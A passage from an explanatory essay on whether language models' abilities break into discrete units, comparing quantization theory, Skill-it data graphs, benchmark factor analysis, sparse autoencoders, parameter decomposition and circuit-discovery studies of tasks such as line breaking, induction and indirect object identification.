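Training on single skills nearly doubled the models' score on tasks that used one skill but hardly changed their score on tasks that combined three. Training on combinations of literary skills made the models better at combining quite different skills, and some of the improvement extended to combinations of more skills than any training text contained. The researchers conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills, which goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory. This meta-skill could be called another quantum, though unlike the independent quanta of the basic theory, it is only useful together with others.

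The way skills fit together also matters. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) uses Countdown puzzles, where the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70 percent of five-number puzzles within 32 attempts, and around 40 percent of six-number puzzles. It also learned formulas of the type A/B + C, although training had included none of them. But success depended on a formula's structure as well as its length, which a theory that only counts the skills in a combination cannot explain.

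### Skills as groups of training data

In *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues define a skill as a unit of behaviour with an associated set of texts. Training on some of the texts must improve the model's average loss on the rest. The definition is deliberately broad and covers both generating questions in Spanish and predicting the text of tax court rulings.

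The more distinctive part of the framework is a graph of which skills help with others. To test whether skill A helps a model learn skill B, one can proceed as follows:

1. Train a model on B's data for a fixed number of steps and measure its loss on unseen examples of B.
2. Train another copy for the same number of steps on an equal mixture of A's and B's data.
3. Draw an arrow from A to B if the second copy has a lower loss on B.

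The second copy has seen only half as much of B, so A's data must be more useful for learning B than the B data it replaced. Testing 23 skills this way would take 276 training runs. A method that needs less compute trains on A alone for a short time and checks whether the loss on B falls. This is a larger version of QDG's comparison of gradients. This test is easier to pass, because A may help with B even if training on B for the same time would help at least as much.

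Some of the arrows are expected. A model's loss on Spanish question generation was 4.1 percent lower when three quarters of its training data consisted of English question generation and question answering in both languages than when it trained on Spanish question generation alone. Other arrows do not correspond to logical prerequisites. When a model learned to add three-digit numbers, practice with the tens digit reduced the number of steps it needed to learn the ones digit by 32 percent, although the ones digit can be computed without the tens. An arrow therefore shows that training on one skill's data helps the model learn another skill, but not that the model uses the first skill to perform the second.

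Whether human categories produce a useful graph depends on the dataset.

| Dataset | Human categories | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions | Type of task | 42.7% |
| Pile of Law | Source of the text | 3.9% |

On Alpaca, training on nearly any category helped with every other, so the categories are of little use in choosing what to train on. On the Pile of Law, training on one category rarely helped with another. Only the Natural Instructions categories had an intermediate pattern that could suggest a useful training order.

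The Skill-it algorithm uses the graph to choose training data. It regularly measures the loss on each skill and gives more weight to data that help with skills whose loss is still high. On a synthetic reasoning task, accuracy was about 36 percentage points higher than with random sampling. When the goal was to learn a single skill, detecting the stance of a text, the loss was 13.6 percent lower than after training only on that skill.

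In the largest test, a model with 3 billion parameters received further training. A billion tokens chosen with the graph gave higher benchmark accuracy than 3 billion drawn equally from all sources. But the training "skills" in that test were the data sources, such as books, Wikipedia and GitHub, and the algorithm chose a single fixed mixture of them. The result is good evidence that measuring how data sources help with tasks can reduce the training needed, but little evidence that the sources are units of ability.

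### Skills as factors in benchmark scores

Factor analysis, a method from psychology, starts from a table of test scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. It represents model i's standardised score on benchmark b as

λ_b1 θ_i1 + λ_b2 θ_i2 + … + noise

where each θ is the model's level on a hidden factor and each λ, called a loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The factors explain why scores rise and fall together. If two benchmarks depend on the same single factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their scores should have a correlation of 0.56.

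Estimates of the number of factors vary widely. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors. They used two language models to propose names for the factors, such as "long-document comprehension", "social and ethical judgment" and "graduate-level reasoning", based on the tasks with the highest loadings. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounts for 75 percent of the variance among 156 models on ten common benchmarks.

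Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests, since a narrow set of benchmarks can reveal only a few ways in which models differ. The number also depends on the stopping rule. Maimon and colleagues aimed to explain 85 percent of the variance, whereas the single-factor analysis kept only factors stronger than those expected from random data. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

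Factors do not always match human task categories. In Maimon and colleagues' results, two question-answering tests belong to different factors, while a summarisation task and a mathematics task share a factor that the researchers associate with precision. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds three factors that together explain 77 percent of the variance in 134 models' safety-test scores. HarmBench and AdvBench both test responses to harmful requests, but their scores belong to different, though correlated, factors. "Refusal of harmful requests" may therefore be too broad a category even for comparing models' behaviour.

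The scores alone do not determine the factors. One analysis could describe models by mathematical ability and language ability, and another by overall ability and the difference between mathematics and language. Both could fit the scores equally well, so researchers have to choose between them. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) ties factors to four benchmarks that its authors regard as tests of distinct skills, such as MATH for mathematics and IFEval for following instructions. This makes the factors' meaning clearer and their names easier to justify, but people have chosen the skills in advance.

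Another problem is that larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so the strongest factor may mostly measure size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this affects both ordinary factor analysis and observational scaling laws, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. An observational scaling law summarises a model's benchmark scores in a few numbers and predicts its performance on other tasks from those numbers instead of its size. In Kearns' alternative, size influences a model's abilities, which then influence its scores, with some measurement error. On a large public leaderboard, this method removed the dominant factor that seemed to stand for size. It also fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on new benchmarks better than observational scaling laws.

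A dominant factor would fit the quantization hypothesis too. If every network learned the same quanta in the same order, the number of quanta a network had learned would determine its score on every benchmark. Further factors would suggest that models do not all follow one sequence, perhaps because their training data differ. They could also be artefacts of factor analysis, which assumes that scores change in proportion to a factor, whereas scores based on quanta would rise in steps.

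### How these skills differ from quanta

| | Who identifies the skill? | Is it discrete? | Do skills combine? | What does the unit belong to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | An algorithm groups tokens and people label the groups | Yes | Not in the basic model | The prediction problem and one network |
| Arora and Goyal | Nobody: the theory assumes a list | A text either requires it or not, but competence is gradual | Yes, in groups of any size | Text |
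| Skill-it | People choose groups of data | Each has its own data, but learning is gradual | One can help a model learn another | Training data |
| Benchmark factors | A statistical method finds them and people or models name them | No | Their contributions add up | A population of models and a set of tests |

Arora and Goyal's result on combinations depends on only one of the two kinds of discreteness that Minniti and colleagues distinguish, namely that each text requires a definite set of skills.

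The basic Quantization Model explains the least about how skills combine, a weakness that Liu and colleagues also criticise. Minniti and colleagues address it by letting one quantum use the outputs of others as its inputs, which specifies how skills combine inside a network. Arora and Goyal do not specify this, and neither does the Skill-it graph, whose arrows only describe learning.

What a unit belongs to matters most for interpretability. A factor can appear because developers who train heavily on mathematics also train heavily on code, even if no model uses the same mechanism for both. Conversely, a mechanism that every model has produces no factor, because it does not make the models' scores differ. For example, placing a comma after "however" is one of the most frequently useful quanta, but factor analysis of current models could not detect it.

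The approaches would treat the track list and the court opinion in Cluster 50 differently. Arora and Goyal's theory would work equally well whether continuing the two texts took one skill or two. Skill-it would test whether training a model on numbered track lists helped it learn numbered legal arguments faster. Factor analysis would require a separate test for each kind of text and many models that sometimes failed those tests. QDG grouped the two texts using only one trained model.

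## Do other ways of taking a model apart find the same units?

If quanta are real parts of a model, methods that start from its activations, weights or training history should find roughly the same units that QDG finds by clustering gradients. Two other methods already agree to some extent, since half of the groups that Gordon and colleagues found with susceptibilities matched a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

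### Sparse autoencoder features as candidate quanta

A sparse autoencoder works on the activations at one point in a model, which for each token are a list x of d numbers. It computes the strengths of M features, where M is usually much larger than d, and then adds up the features to get an approximation x̂ of the original list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has a direction, which is one column of the matrix W_dec, and a strength, which is one entry of f. In the standard version, the directions have length 1 and training minimises

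|x − x̂|² + λ × (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_M)

Training penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, so nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature and try to describe what those texts have in common.

A small autoencoder reduces its error most by using its features for common properties. If every feature removes the same error e each time it is active, a feature active on a fraction p of tokens lowers the mean error by p × e, so the best M features are the M most common ones. If their frequencies follow the power law in QH3, the remaining error falls as M^(−α), as in the Quantization Model with features in place of quanta.

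Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic saw this pattern in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and looked for features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. The larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts. A concept had about a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features in use.

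However, this is the order in which features appear as autoencoders get larger, which can differ from the order in which the model learned the concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest autoencoder, so the autoencoder missed concepts that the model had learned.

Features also differ from quanta in that a feature is information available at some point in the model, while a quantum is a computation that improves a prediction. A feature for France could be useful to hundreds of skills, and a single skill such as addition needs many features.

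### Does a larger dictionary find smaller units?

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on the same one-layer model. A small one had a single feature for text in base64, a code that represents data as strings of letters and digits. A larger one had three: one for letters in such strings, one for digits in them, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. The paper calls this feature splitting. If features were quanta, it would be unclear whether the model had one quantum for base64 or three.

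Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the features of a sparse autoencoder of some size form a complete list of indivisible units. To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed the information they carry. Others could replace existing features that behaved similarly.

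"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether features are indivisible by training a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. Features from a large autoencoder were often combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

The training objective helps explain why such combinations get their own features. Suppose three perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, occur together. Representing them with three features adds a penalty of 3λ, but a single feature for their sum has strength √3 and adds a penalty of only about 1.7λ. A frequent combination can therefore get its own feature even if the model always handles the parts separately.

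Larger autoencoders can thus split broad features and merge separate ones, and neither change has to reflect how the model computes. The quantization hypothesis could still be true, since a model could have indivisible skills that autoencoders fail to find. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for such units by other means or choosing an autoencoder size that suits the task.

### Features that lie on curves

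Some properties have no natural division into features. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months in the same way. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the position on the circle changed the answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The circle helps with such questions because moving forward one day is the same rotation, about 51 degrees, from any starting day.

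A circle needs two dimensions, and Engels and colleagues argue that it cannot be split into two independent one-dimensional features. An autoencoder can only approximate it with a set of separate directions. With seven features, it might have one for each day of the week. More features always approximate a continuous curve more closely, so the number of features depends on the autoencoder's size and not on how many things the model has learned.

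Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out the consequences in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*. They adapted Brill's theory of scaling to an autoencoder that must divide its M features among many properties, some of which lie on curves or surfaces. Suppose the i-th most common property has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that giving it n features leaves an error proportional to n^(−β). Properties on many-dimensional surfaces tend to have a small β, because it takes many features to cover them finely. The best allocation gives the i-th property a number of features proportional to

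i^(−(1+α)/(1+β))

If β is greater than α, the number of properties that get at least one feature grows in proportion to M. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)), because the autoencoder keeps adding features to the most common properties. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, for example, an autoencoder with a million features would cover only about 12,000 properties, and more than a quarter of its features would go to the most common one.

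Michaud, Gorton and McGrath did not settle which case applies to real models. In the unfavourable case, a list of a million features would greatly overstate the number of distinct things the model represents.

### How a model decides where to break a line

The line-break skill allows a more direct comparison, because QDG found it as one cluster in a small Pythia model and researchers at Anthropic later analysed the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppose earlier lines in a document are at most 60 characters long and the current line has 54. If the next word is "aluminum", which needs nine more characters including the space, the line must break, but "of" would still fit. The model receives tokens without their lengths, so it has to learn them.

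Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced the computation through several stages:

1. **Counting.** Attention heads in the first layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. Each head gives only a rough estimate, and their combined output is more precise.
2. **Measuring the line width.** The model also represents the length of the earlier lines, which attention heads can look up at the previous line break.
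3. **Comparing.** Other heads, called boundary heads, attend strongly to the previous line break when the current count is close to the line width. Different heads respond at different distances from the limit, so together they indicate how much room is left.
4. **Deciding.** The model combines the remaining room with the length of the likely next word. These two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple linear boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it does not.

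The model represents the character count as a position on a curve. For counts from 1 to 150, six dimensions capture about 95 percent of the variation. The curve keeps neighbouring counts similar and distant ones distinct. A straight line would make it hard to distinguish 54 from 55, and a separate direction for every count would take 150 dimensions. Boundary heads compare the count with the line width, which also lies on a curve, by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that a count of 54 can line up with a width of 60.

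Gurnee and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by changing the model's activations. When they replaced the represented count with a different one, the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Inserting certain characters, such as "@@", could also draw the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupt the prediction.

The same mechanism can also be described in terms of features. A dictionary of sparse features contains a family of features that are active over overlapping ranges of counts. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions valid but found the curve simpler, because rotating one curve replaces a long list of interactions between separate features.

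This mechanism could count as one quantum or several, depending on which part of the definition one uses. Counting characters and measuring the width of earlier lines are different computations, and each could exist without the other, which suggests several quanta. But neither improves the prediction much unless the model can compare their results, so the loss might fall only when the whole mechanism works. The mechanism could therefore be a single quantum if judged by its effect on the loss.

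The final stage also depends on a prediction of the next word, which can use any information the model has about the text. A line break is therefore polygenic even if the rest of the mechanism is a single unit.

The skill may not be discrete, either. If the model's estimate of the remaining room is off by up to three characters, it will make mistakes only when a word fits or fails to fit by about that much. These mistakes become gradually rarer as the estimate becomes more precise. A larger model could therefore improve at the skill as the manifold theory of scaling describes, by representing the same quantity at finer resolution.

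Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than the 19-million-parameter Pythia model, which is an important limitation of the comparison. The Pythia model may use a cruder method, such as predicting a break after roughly a certain number of tokens. The two models could then share the behaviour that defines the cluster without sharing a mechanism.

### Splitting the parameters instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights, which brings it closer to the idea of a quantum as a computational module. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write the full list of a network's parameters as a sum of components. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

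Unlike QDG, this allows several mechanisms to contribute to one token. A prediction that uses both copying and succession would need the components for both. Each component would have its own list of inputs, and these lists could overlap. Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, a related method by Chrisman and colleagues, is closer to QDG because it works with gradients. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes it as learning a set of directions in parameter space and reconstructing each sample's gradient from a few of them.

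The original method was very expensive, because every component was as large as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix W separately into rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W ≈ U_1 V_1ᵀ + U_2 V_2ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

When the matrix receives an activation x, subcomponent c takes the dot product of x and V_c, multiplies U_c by the result, and adds that to the output. For a 768-by-768 matrix, a subcomponent has 1,536 numbers, while the full matrix has about 590,000. Subcomponents that tend to be active together can later form a full component.

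A separate small network estimates each subcomponent's causal importance g for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 0 means that removing the subcomponent doesn't change the model's output. Training pushes these values down so that as few subcomponents as possible are important for each token.

The most demanding requirement is that removing any or all of the unimportant subcomponents, wholly or partly, must not affect the output. Only testing the removal of all of them at once would be too easy. If two subcomponents had large but opposite effects, removing both would change nothing, so both would seem unimportant, even though removing only one would spoil the prediction.

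The requirement also discourages feature splitting. Suppose the method replaces one real mechanism with 100 narrow versions of it, each for a different kind of text. Using only the right version for each text would reproduce the model's output. The other 99 would count as unimportant, so under the requirement, switching any of them back on should make no difference. But they would add to the output and make it much too large.

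### How far has parameter decomposition reached?

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed all of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model except its embedding and unembedding matrices. Their method, VPD, searches for the combinations of subcomponents whose removal most damages the output, and trains the decomposition to withstand those removals. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 were important for each token.

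In the basic Quantization Model, the use frequencies sum to 1 because every token needs one quantum. The corresponding sum for the subcomponents is 205. A subcomponent is a small piece of one matrix, and a skill could require many of them, so this sum doesn't imply that each token depends on 205 quanta. Finding quanta this way therefore also requires deciding which subcomponents belong together. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method for grouping them but rarely used it, because individual subcomponents were usually interpretable.

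The result on feature splitting is the strongest evidence that the network has a natural number of units. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents even when the number available varied from half to four times the usual (this count uses a different criterion from the one that gave 10,000). Transcoders, which imitate a model's MLP layers with sparse features, instead used nearly all their features at every size tested. A stable number is what we would expect if the network had a fixed set of parts, though different runs could still find different subcomponents.

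The subcomponents only partly reproduce the model. The table shows the loss when different parts of the decomposition are active, and the share of its original training the model had taken to reach the same loss.

| Active parts | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| The important ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
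| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Keeping only the subcomponents marked as important therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. The loss in performance might come from errors in the decomposition, or from removing many parts that were marked as unimportant but each contribute a little. The decomposition also fails when the search for harmful combinations runs long enough. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable, but it is unclear how much a faithful decomposition should withstand.

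Some subcomponents are still divisible. A few seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activation pointed along V_c and the other when it pointed the opposite way. A penalty on frequently used subcomponents favors separating such pairs, but Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that they chose the best measure of simplicity. A different measure might lead to different boundaries between subcomponents.

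Larger models have been harder to decompose. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models and compared it with the paper's own method, ASPD. The paper's test gave a language model four texts on which a component was active and one that belonged to a different component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

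| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

ASPD learns sparse features and weight components together, and a component is active exactly when its feature is. It trains each component to reproduce the output of its own matrix, whereas VPD mainly uses the output of the whole model. Cao and colleagues point out that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways and that the weights alone do not determine which decomposition the model uses, so they use the activations to choose one.

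This makes the components easier to interpret, but it is a weaker test of whether they are real units. Tying every component to a sparse feature could bring back the problems of feature splitting. ASPD also drops VPD's requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because adding it had mixed or harmful effects in the ASPD experiments. The comparison is still a serious problem for VPD, whose results on the two larger models were close to guessing even under more favourable settings.

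By late 2026, parameter decomposition had covered all the main weight matrices only in small models. The largest was GPT-2 small, which Cao and colleagues split into 442,368 components. In models with billions of parameters, they decomposed one matrix at a time.

### Induction under different methods

Researchers have studied induction, a kind of copying, with several methods that divide it differently. QDG did not easily group it into one cluster, while Baherwani and colleagues traced it mainly to two attention heads.

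In VPD's decomposition, attention to recent tokens comes mostly from a pair of subcomponents spread over several heads, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix. They are important on 96.7 and 99.8 percent of tokens. A pair used this widely can hardly belong to induction alone, so it would have to be a separate quantum that induction depends on.

ASPD also divides induction by content. In one of GPT-2 small's induction heads, Cao and colleagues found one component active on names and another active on tokens following names. Removing this pair from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern in sentences with a repeated name. They had expected more specific components, such as one for the token after "John", but the decomposition did not separate these.

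An inventory of quanta could therefore contain one general copying skill, two parts of it, or a family of copying skills for different kinds of token. The methods were applied to different models, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between those models. A fair comparison would apply all the methods to one model and check whether removing a unit found by one method also removes the units found by the others.

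### Recovering quanta from training checkpoints

Minniti and colleagues, whose theory orders quanta by demand and conditional complexity, looked for quanta in a model's training history. They trained a very small transformer, with three layers and about 29,000 parameters, to write numbers of up to six digits in words, such as "three hundred forty six" for 346. They used only 300 training examples.

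At each checkpoint they estimated how much the next stretch of training would help a particular prediction. For a prediction e and a checkpoint t, the estimate is

P(e,t) ≈ Λ_t × (gradient of the loss on e · gradient of the training loss)

where Λ_t is the sum of the learning rates over that stretch. QDG compares the gradients of two tokens in a finished model. Here, the comparison is between one prediction and the whole training set, repeated throughout training and separately for each layer.

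They then approximated this table of numbers by a sum of simple patterns:

P(e,t) ≈ a_1(e) ρ_1(t) + a_2(e) ρ_2(t) + …

Each a_q(e) is either 0 or 1, and each ρ_q(t) is zero or positive. A candidate quantum is a set of predictions and a curve showing when training improved them. One prediction can belong to several sets. The procedure adds patterns one at a time and stops when the next would explain less than 3 percent of the original variation in its layer, which gave 13 candidates. A threshold of 1 percent gave 22, so the method does not establish how many quanta there are.

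The 13 patterns, restricted to values of 0 or 1, explained 45 to 53 percent of the variation in the three layers. The same number of unrestricted patterns, which could include predictions to different degrees and with negative effects, explained 75 to 79 percent. Unrestricted patterns always fit at least as well, but this gap is large. About a fifth of the total effect was negative, meaning that training made some predictions temporarily worse. The candidates cannot represent these negative effects.

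Minniti and colleagues then built a smaller network, called a Q-model, out of the candidates. A gate for each candidate determines whether it is active. They trained the Q-model to reproduce the transformer's internal updates at 200 checkpoints. On average, between four and five candidates were active for each prediction. The table compares the two models on 300 new numbers.

| | Transformer | Q-model |
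|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 29,196 | 10,432 |
| Words predicted correctly, given the correct preceding words | 93.1% | 86.3% |
| Complete number names written correctly | 70.3% | 45.7% |

The Q-model and the transformer chose the same next word 84.7 percent of the time. The result for complete names is much worse because one wrong word makes the whole name wrong. The Q-model loses about a third of the transformer's ability to do the task from start to finish.

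This is only moderate evidence that the candidates are the transformer's own units. The Q-model learned to imitate the transformer, and a network of its size might do reasonably well even with 13 arbitrary sets of predictions. Minniti and colleagues say that changes to the Q-model still need to be checked against the mechanisms in the transformer, and that nobody knows whether other training runs would give the same units.

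The candidates are also only partly recognisable as skills. Minniti and colleagues chose a short description for each one and tested it on new examples using the F1 score, which is 1 when a description picks out exactly the right predictions. Only six of the 13 descriptions scored at least 0.7. One of the better ones was "emit value and chunk has hundreds", which applies to the word "forty" in 346. Another was "unit lexeme or 5-digit input", which looks more like a mixture than a single skill because it joins two apparently unrelated conditions.

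The order of learning broadly agreed with their theory, since candidates that were rarer or involved more of the network tended to appear later. The candidates' average curve also followed the transformer's improvement on new examples almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.991. Some of this agreement is expected, because P(e,t) is itself an estimate of how much the loss falls.

For comparison, Minniti and colleagues wrote their own program for naming numbers and divided it into 20 quanta, with separate routines for choosing a digit, deciding whether "thousand" comes next and so on. They trained a Q-model with this structure, then trained a larger transformer to match the Q-model's internal messages as well as to predict the right words. The transformer got 94.7 percent of complete names right, compared with 84.9 percent for the same transformer trained without this guidance. Accuracy improved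 most on numbers that the ordinary transformer handled badly, including those with zeros in the middle, such as 3002, where it rose from 61.7 to 89.0 percent. The human division worked well, and the size of the improvement suggests that the ordinary transformer had not learned it by itself.

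## Are model-derived units a better way to say what counts as one task?

People can divide a task correctly in a way that doesn't match how a model performs it, as with the number-naming routines that Minniti and colleagues wrote by hand. Units recovered from a model, however, can be hard for people to describe. We need to know what a good unit should do before we can choose between the two kinds.

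### Four tests of a good unit

Suppose that the unit is a group of prompts that someone wants to treat as one task. There are four things to ask of it:

1. Do its members share a mechanism? If they do, an intervention that changes the model's answers to some of the prompts should change its answers to the others in the same way.
2. Is it stable? Much the same group should appear with another random seed, another sample of prompts or another setting of the method, and ideally in another model.
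3. Does it predict learning? Training on some members should help with the rest, or the model should learn them at about the same time.
4. Can people use it? Someone should be able to describe the group and decide whether a new prompt belongs to it.

Extreme groupings pass some of these tests trivially. If every prompt is its own group, no group mixes mechanisms, but nothing learned about one prompt applies to any other. A single group containing all text is perfectly stable and easy to describe, but it doesn't distinguish one task from another. A fair test therefore compares a grouping with the same number of random groups, matched in size.

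The right test also depends on the purpose. Someone choosing training data mainly needs groups that predict learning and may not care how the model works inside. But changing how a model responds to dangerous requests requires groups whose members share a mechanism.

### Testing for a shared mechanism

Most of the evidence on shared mechanisms comes from circuit discovery. Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and whose edges carry one node's output to another. They score the edges by importance and keep the highest-scoring ones. They replace the values on all other edges with values from a counterfactual prompt, which calls for a different answer. For "The book on the table", the counterfactual could be "The books on the table", which needs a plural verb. If the model still favours a singular verb, the edges they kept are enough to produce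 the behaviour.

The usual score is faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the model favours the right answer over the counterfactual one. G is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every edge replaced. If m is 4 for G, −2 for ∅ and 2.5 for C, the faithfulness is 4.5/6, or 0.75. To test whether two groups of prompts share a mechanism, researchers can find a circuit on one group and measure its faithfulness on the other.

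A high score on a single group is not enough. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two unrelated tasks in equal parts. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then has to say what box D contains. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

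| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's task, so the tasks use different mechanisms. The mixed circuit does well on both, and 98 percent of its edges also appear in at least one of the separate circuits. The procedure combined the two mechanisms into one circuit. Most circuit studies average over all the prompts that a person has grouped as one task, so they would not reveal whether the group involved two mechanisms.

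### Human tasks that split inside a model

The best-known example is arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models answer arithmetic prompts with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. Each heuristic is a rough rule that individual neurons carry out, such as promoting results that lie in a certain range or contain a certain pattern of digits. Several rules can single out an answer that none determines alone. If one promotes results in the sixties and another promotes results that end in 4, together they favour 64.

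"Arithmetic" is then too broad a category, but it doesn't divide neatly into smaller ones. Sums with results in the sixties share one heuristic, and sums with results ending in 4 share another, so a single sum belongs to several overlapping groups. These sums are again polygenic samples, even though people have a single algorithm that works well for arithmetic.

Rai and colleagues looked for splits within four tasks that interpretability researchers often study. Besides addition and entity binding, they used sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated sequence, and indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should answer "Mary". They wrote several variants of each task, for example with three people instead of two or with letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested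 it on the others, in up to three models per task. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the circuit lost more faithfulness than chance variation in the test prompts could explain.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
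| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In every pair of sequence completion variants, each variant's circuit also worked on the other, so some human categories do match what a model does. There were only seven pairs, out of 136, where neither circuit worked on the other variant. The most common result was that one circuit worked on both variants and the other worked only on its own. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers could also add two, but not the reverse.

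One-way transfer is a problem for sorting prompts into tasks. We normally assume that if A is the same task as B, then B is the same task as A, but a circuit for A can work on B when the circuit for B doesn't work on A. Transfer may also not give definite boundaries between tasks. In one set of variants, a prompt listed several objects in boxes, and the question was about the first, the second and so on up to the eighth. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, with transfer weakening steadily in between. Neighbouring positions could reasonably count as one task, but the first and eighth could not, and there is no obvious place to put the boundary.

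Addition looks more unified here than in the work on heuristics, probably because the methods operate at different levels. Rai and colleagues' circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers, so two sums can use quite different neurons in the same MLP layer and still have nearly the same circuit.

### The same question in different words

Rewording a prompt can matter as much as changing the problem. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the prompts about singular and plural verbs fell into two groups of templates. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits also differed between templates for indirect object identification and a number-comparison task,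 in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

They also found a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt, but when they used it to intervene on another prompt from the same task, the model became more likely to choose a singular verb. This is a practical danger because anyone who had tested the intervention only on prompts like the first would have expected the opposite.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) examined how such circuits differ. Their method starts from an attention head and traces which earlier components caused it to attend to a particular word, and through which directions in the activations. They applied it to indirect object identification with two name orders and 15 sentence wordings. The answer is the first name in one order ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to") and the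 second name in the other ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to").

GPT-2's circuits fell into two clusters, one for each order of names. In both clusters, the same attention head moves the correct name to the output, but it receives different information. When the answer is the second name, earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the automatic labelling describes as the second item in a parallel pair. That signal is useless when the answer comes first, and the model relies on more general cues about sentence structure. Whether the two kinds of prompt count as one task therefore depends on whether an intervention would target the shared last step or the steps before it.

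Pythia-160M divides the same prompts differently. Its circuits form a larger number of small clusters that follow the wording of the sentence much more than the order of names. Human categories can also divide prompts in the wrong place. In a multilingual model, prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by sentence template and then by language. A Spanish prompt could therefore have more in common with its English translation than with a Spanish prompt that puts the names in the other order.

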